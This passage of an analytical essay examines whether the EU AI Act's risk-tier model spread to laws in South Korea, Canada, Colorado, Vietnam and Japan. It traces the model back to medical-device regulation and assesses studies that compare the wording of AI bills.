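Medical devices show why this model tends to include risk classes. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation has four (I, IIa, IIb and III). The manufacturer of an ordinary wheelchair (class I) can assess it alone, but from class IIa upwards an independent "notified body" has to take part. Class III, which includes heart valves, gets the strictest review. The assessment happens before the sale, when nobody knows which patient a faulty device might hurt, so the manufacturer needs a rule that sets the procedure in advance. A case-by-case test like the one in Article 22 of the GDPR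 can be applied after someone complains.

The AI Act also uses these medical classes directly. An AI system that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if product law requires an outside body to assess the product. Software that helps doctors diagnose disease is normally in class IIa or higher, which requires such an assessment, so an AI program that reads X-rays is normally high-risk because of its class under medical device law.

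However, product law doesn't always need several levels, since the EU's toy safety rules apply the same basic requirements to every toy. Product law also has nothing like Annex III or the Act's banned practices. Copying it therefore explains the form of the high-risk class much better than its contents. Crum counts 44 of the Act's 113 articles as specifically about high-risk systems, so the borrowed part is large.

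The product-safety template may also explain why the 2021 bill gave affected people no new rights. Product-safety law regulates manufacturers and gives powers to authorities, while a patient with a defective hip implant seeks compensation under liability law. Almada and Radu, whose argument Crum summarises, think this template compromises the Act's aim of protecting fundamental rights. If other countries copy the Act, they may copy that weakness too.

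### Five laws outside the EU

The next table applies the same questions to five laws and bills. A law or bill counts as drift only if it began with named rights for affected people and later replaced those rights with risk tiers or made them depend on the tiers.

| Law or bill | Did it begin with named rights? | Risk tiers | Similarity to the EU's Act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Framework Act | No | "High-impact" class, no banned practices | Similar structure and list, different name | In force since 22 January 2026 |
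| Canada, AI and Data Act | No | "High-impact" class | Little at first, more after proposed amendments | Lapsed on 6 January 2025 |
| Colorado, AI Act | Only within the high-risk class | "High-risk" class | Same name, partly different list | Start postponed to 30 June 2026 |
| Vietnam, AI Law | No | High, medium and low risk | Similar levels and procedures | In force since 1 March 2026 |
| Japan, AI promotion act | No | None | Little | Adopted in 2025, no penalties |

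None of the five shifted from a rights-based to a risk-tiered approach. Brazil's bill fits the usual account of that shift better than any of them, because it limited three formerly universal rights to high-risk systems.

The best evidence that one country copied another's AI law is an account by Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University who advised South Korea's science ministry. In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026), Park writes that the ministry asked for expert advice immediately after the European Commission published its bill in 2021. He advised against following the bill, but the ministry modelled its law on the EU's, with lighter duties. He says it did so because it wanted to pass a law quickly and extend its authority to AI, and because it needed the support of progressive lawmakers and activist groups that wanted strict safeguards. Park has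 opposed the EU model for years and has a role in the presidential council that ordered amendments to the law, so this is a critic's account of the ministry's motives.

Korea's activist groups campaigned for an EU-style law, including bans on some uses of AI. The law they got has a risk class but no bans. The ministry originally wanted the law to include the principle "allow first, regulate later". The groups criticized the principle, the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting it in 2023, and the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended. The next parliament removed the principle before passing the law in December 2024. At least on this point, negotiation made the Korean text more protective.

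The origin of the class's name is hard to trace. In November 2024 a committee merged nineteen bills and changed "high-risk" to "high-impact". Park sees the influence of Canada's bill, which already used that term. But Lee Hae-min, the lawmaker who proposed the change, gave a different reason in Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"*. Lee argued that regulating "impact" would protect people affected by AI as well as its users, but admitted that the industries covered were not significantly different. Both accounts could be true, since Lee could have borrowed Canada's term for this reason.

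The law did not do what Lee hoped. If an employer buys screening software and rejects an applicant, the ministry's rules treat the employer as a "user" whom the software company must inform and protect, and the applicant as only an "affected person". The Act's opening principles say that affected people should be able to get an explanation where this is technically and reasonably possible, but according to Park the only regulatory duty that protects them is the impact assessment. He blames this partly on the ministry's history as a telecoms regulator, since telecoms law protects subscribers from network companies. If he is right, Korea combined a transplant from Brussels with one from its own telecoms law, and the second changed who benefits from the first, which is close to what Legrand warned about.

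The highest administrative fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. A lawyer quoted in Kim's (2026) ZDNet Korea report, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, said it was still unclear in November 2026, ten months after the law took effect, which companies owed which duties. Lawmakers are also still arguing over which systems belong in the class. Ahn (2026) counts nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would add software that assigns work or manages staff.

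Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was part of Bill C-27, which the government introduced in June 2022. The act would have put the strictest duties on "high-impact" systems but left later regulations to define them. In autumn 2023 the responsible minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed seven classes of high-impact system, including employment, health care and policing, which brought the bill closer to the EU's list. A separate part of the bill, on privacy, would have given people the right to ask for an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affected them. The bill contained both rights and tiers from the start, so neither replaced the other. It died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

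Canada also had tiers before the EU did. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal agencies since 2019 and sorts their systems into four impact levels. Agencies determine the level with a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* includes in its survey of risk-based rules outside the EU. The Commission proposed its bill two years after the directive. The EU may have influenced Canada's later list, but Canada can't have gotten the idea of sorting systems by impact from the EU.

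Colorado's 2024 act covers "high-risk" systems that make, or play a substantial part in, important decisions about education, jobs, lending, government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. If such a system contributes to a decision against someone, that person can learn the reasons, correct wrong data and appeal to a human where feasible. Colorado gives a rejected job applicant more rights than Korea does, but only the state's attorney general can enforce the act.

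The term "high-risk" matches the EU's, but the list of uses it covers looks American. Annex III has no separate entries for housing or legal services, whereas older federal laws against discrimination cover housing, jobs and credit. A California bill, AB 331, used the word "deployer" for an organisation that uses a system in January 2023, before the European Parliament adopted it in June in place of the Commission's "user", so the word does not appear to be a European borrowing. American states also copy each other. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes Illinois's new law on AI laboratories as the third part of what appears to be an intentionally coordinated set.

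**Vietnam.** Vietnam first put AI rules in a law on the digital technology industry, passed in June 2025. In December, three weeks before those rules were due to take effect, it passed a separate AI law that replaced them. The new law has three levels of risk. The middle level covers systems that could mislead people who don't realise they are dealing with AI, much like the EU's disclosure rules for chatbots. High-risk systems must go through a conformity assessment, a procedure used in European product-safety law, although Vietnam has no European market to harmonise. Of the four laws with tiers, Vietnam's is closest in form to the EU's. Copying is therefore likely, though the drafters could have taken the procedure from Vietnam's own product-safety law.

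Knowing about the EU's law was not enough to produce risk tiers in Japan. Its 2025 act promotes AI research and use, and relies on government guidance and cooperation with companies instead of penalties. It has neither risk tiers nor named rights. Japanese officials knew the European model well, since they had observed the Council of Europe negotiations and objected there to both the rights and the highest risk level in the first draft.

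Japan did not start with a rights-based proposal, so its law is not evidence of what happens to one in negotiation. But the law does suggest a condition for tiers that the usual account leaves out. Tiers distribute burdens among companies, so if a law imposes almost no burdens, neither companies nor officials have much reason to ask for a high-risk class.

### Studies of shared wording

The broadest software comparison of AI laws is a student project, Silva (2024), *Decoding Global AI Governance*, which collected 1,065 laws, bills and strategy documents from 64 countries, the EU and the African Union. The software turned each text into a list of numbers representing its vocabulary and meaning, then scored how closely any two lists matched. Similarity to the EU was 88% for Singapore, 87% for Canada, 83% for South Korea, 82% for Japan, 81% for the United States and 74% for Australia. Silva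 concludes that the EU has had a substantial influence worldwide.

The scores don't support that conclusion very well. South Korea and Japan are one point apart, yet South Korea's law has a high-impact class and Japan's has no tiers. Both countries adopted their laws after the study, so the scores reflect earlier documents, and most of the documents in the collection are national strategies. AI policy documents also tend to discuss the same things (innovation, safety, fairness), so a high score may only mean that they share a subject. Even the lowest score Silva reports, between China and South Korea, is 71%. The collection covered official documents in English, Spanish and Portuguese, so it could include Korean and Japanese texts only in translation.

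A stricter method is to look for shared sentences. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit et al., 2026), a joint project of Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union, compares 1,804 American AI bills from January 2023 to April 2025 with three model bills. It counts a bill as highly similar to a model bill if at least ten of the model's sentences, each ten words or longer, have a similarity score of at least 80% against the bill's text. It doesn't compare American bills with the EU's AI Act.

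| Model bill | Source | Highly similar bills |
|---|---|---|
| Online Civil Rights Act | Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law | 12 |
| Workday model bill | Reportedly Workday, a human resources software company | 9 |
| Model State AI Act | American Legislative Exchange Council | 4 |

At most 25 of the 1,804 bills (about 1.4%) closely match any of the three models, so word-for-word copying was rare. However, many of the bills only set up task forces or deal with deepfakes, and so had little reason to use the models. The civil rights group's model had more matches than the company's, so it is again risky to treat copied text as a sign of industry influence.

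The method works best when the order of the clauses also matches. Pham and colleagues found that the AI Civil Rights Act, a 2024 bill in Congress, follows the Lawyers' Committee model almost sentence by sentence, except for a missing part on data security. Two teams are unlikely to have written such similar texts independently, and the Committee endorsed the bill.

Even close matches may not show who copied whom. The Lawyers' Committee published its model in December 2023, yet four of the similar bills date from 2023. Their sponsors may have seen an early draft, or the Committee may have borrowed from their bills. The researchers also used the latest version of each bill, so some of the shared text may have been added later. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026), which counts identical phrases of five, eight and ten words in guidance for schools, states that its matches do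 not imply a direction of influence.

Two laws can also match because their drafters copied a third text. The EU's final Act and Colorado's law define an AI system in nearly the same words, as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Both follow the OECD's definition, as revised in November 2023. A program comparing the two laws would flag the match, but that would not show that Colorado copied the EU.

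*Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* lists other common sources: an OECD framework for classifying AI systems, the risk management framework of the US standards institute, international technical standards and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. In that declaration, 28 countries and the EU accepted that governments might classify risks according to national circumstances. The EU takes part in much of this work, so these sources are not independent of it. The EU also told its negotiators to push the Council of Europe towards a risk-based approach compatible with the AI Act. European ideas can therefore reach a country through an international text, a route that a comparison with the AI Act alone would miss.

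Legislatures that face the same problem can write similar lists of serious AI uses without copying each other. Companies in many countries use software to screen job applicants and borrowers, and people lose jobs and homes because of mistakes in those fields. Any such list would probably include hiring and lending.

### Copying or experimenting

Crum argues that the AI Act is unlikely to become a worldwide template in the way the GDPR did. His alternative is "experimentalist governance", a concept from the political scientists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. In this model, governments share a problem that none knows how best to solve, so each tries its own solution while watching the others and borrowing selectively.

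Crum expects companies to adapt AI products to each country more easily than social networks can, so they have less reason to follow EU rules everywhere. He also thinks other countries can't easily copy the Act, because it leaves many standards for later and uses two systems of supervision, one mostly national for high-risk uses and one centralised for general-purpose models. He made these arguments in advance, from the text and the market, and did not count foreign laws.

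The argument about the market mainly concerns companies and is little help in predicting what legislators will do. The argument about the text could also support the opposite conclusion, since an unfinished law may be easier to copy. Korea took the general structure and let its ministry fill in the details. Crum thought the Act's bans were among the parts other countries might well copy, because the bans are specific, but Korea took the high-risk class and left the bans out.

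Park writes that the Korean ministry tried to lighten its law through detailed rules during a worldwide turn towards lighter regulation, which included the failure of Canada's bill. This also supports Crum's account, because the ministry was apparently adjusting to what other governments were doing. However, it could not have been learning from the results of their laws, because the EU's high-risk duties had not taken effect and Canada's bill never became law.

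How many countries have copied the AI Act depends on what counts as a copy. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, reports a study that found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. It also singles out Peru, which has two AI laws that echo the EU's but, according to analysts, too little oversight to enforce them. Park's list of places that have adopted or proposed broad AI laws also includes South Korea, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Vietnam and Colorado. But Park counts any law that applies one set of rules across sectors, whether or not its drafters took those rules from the EU.
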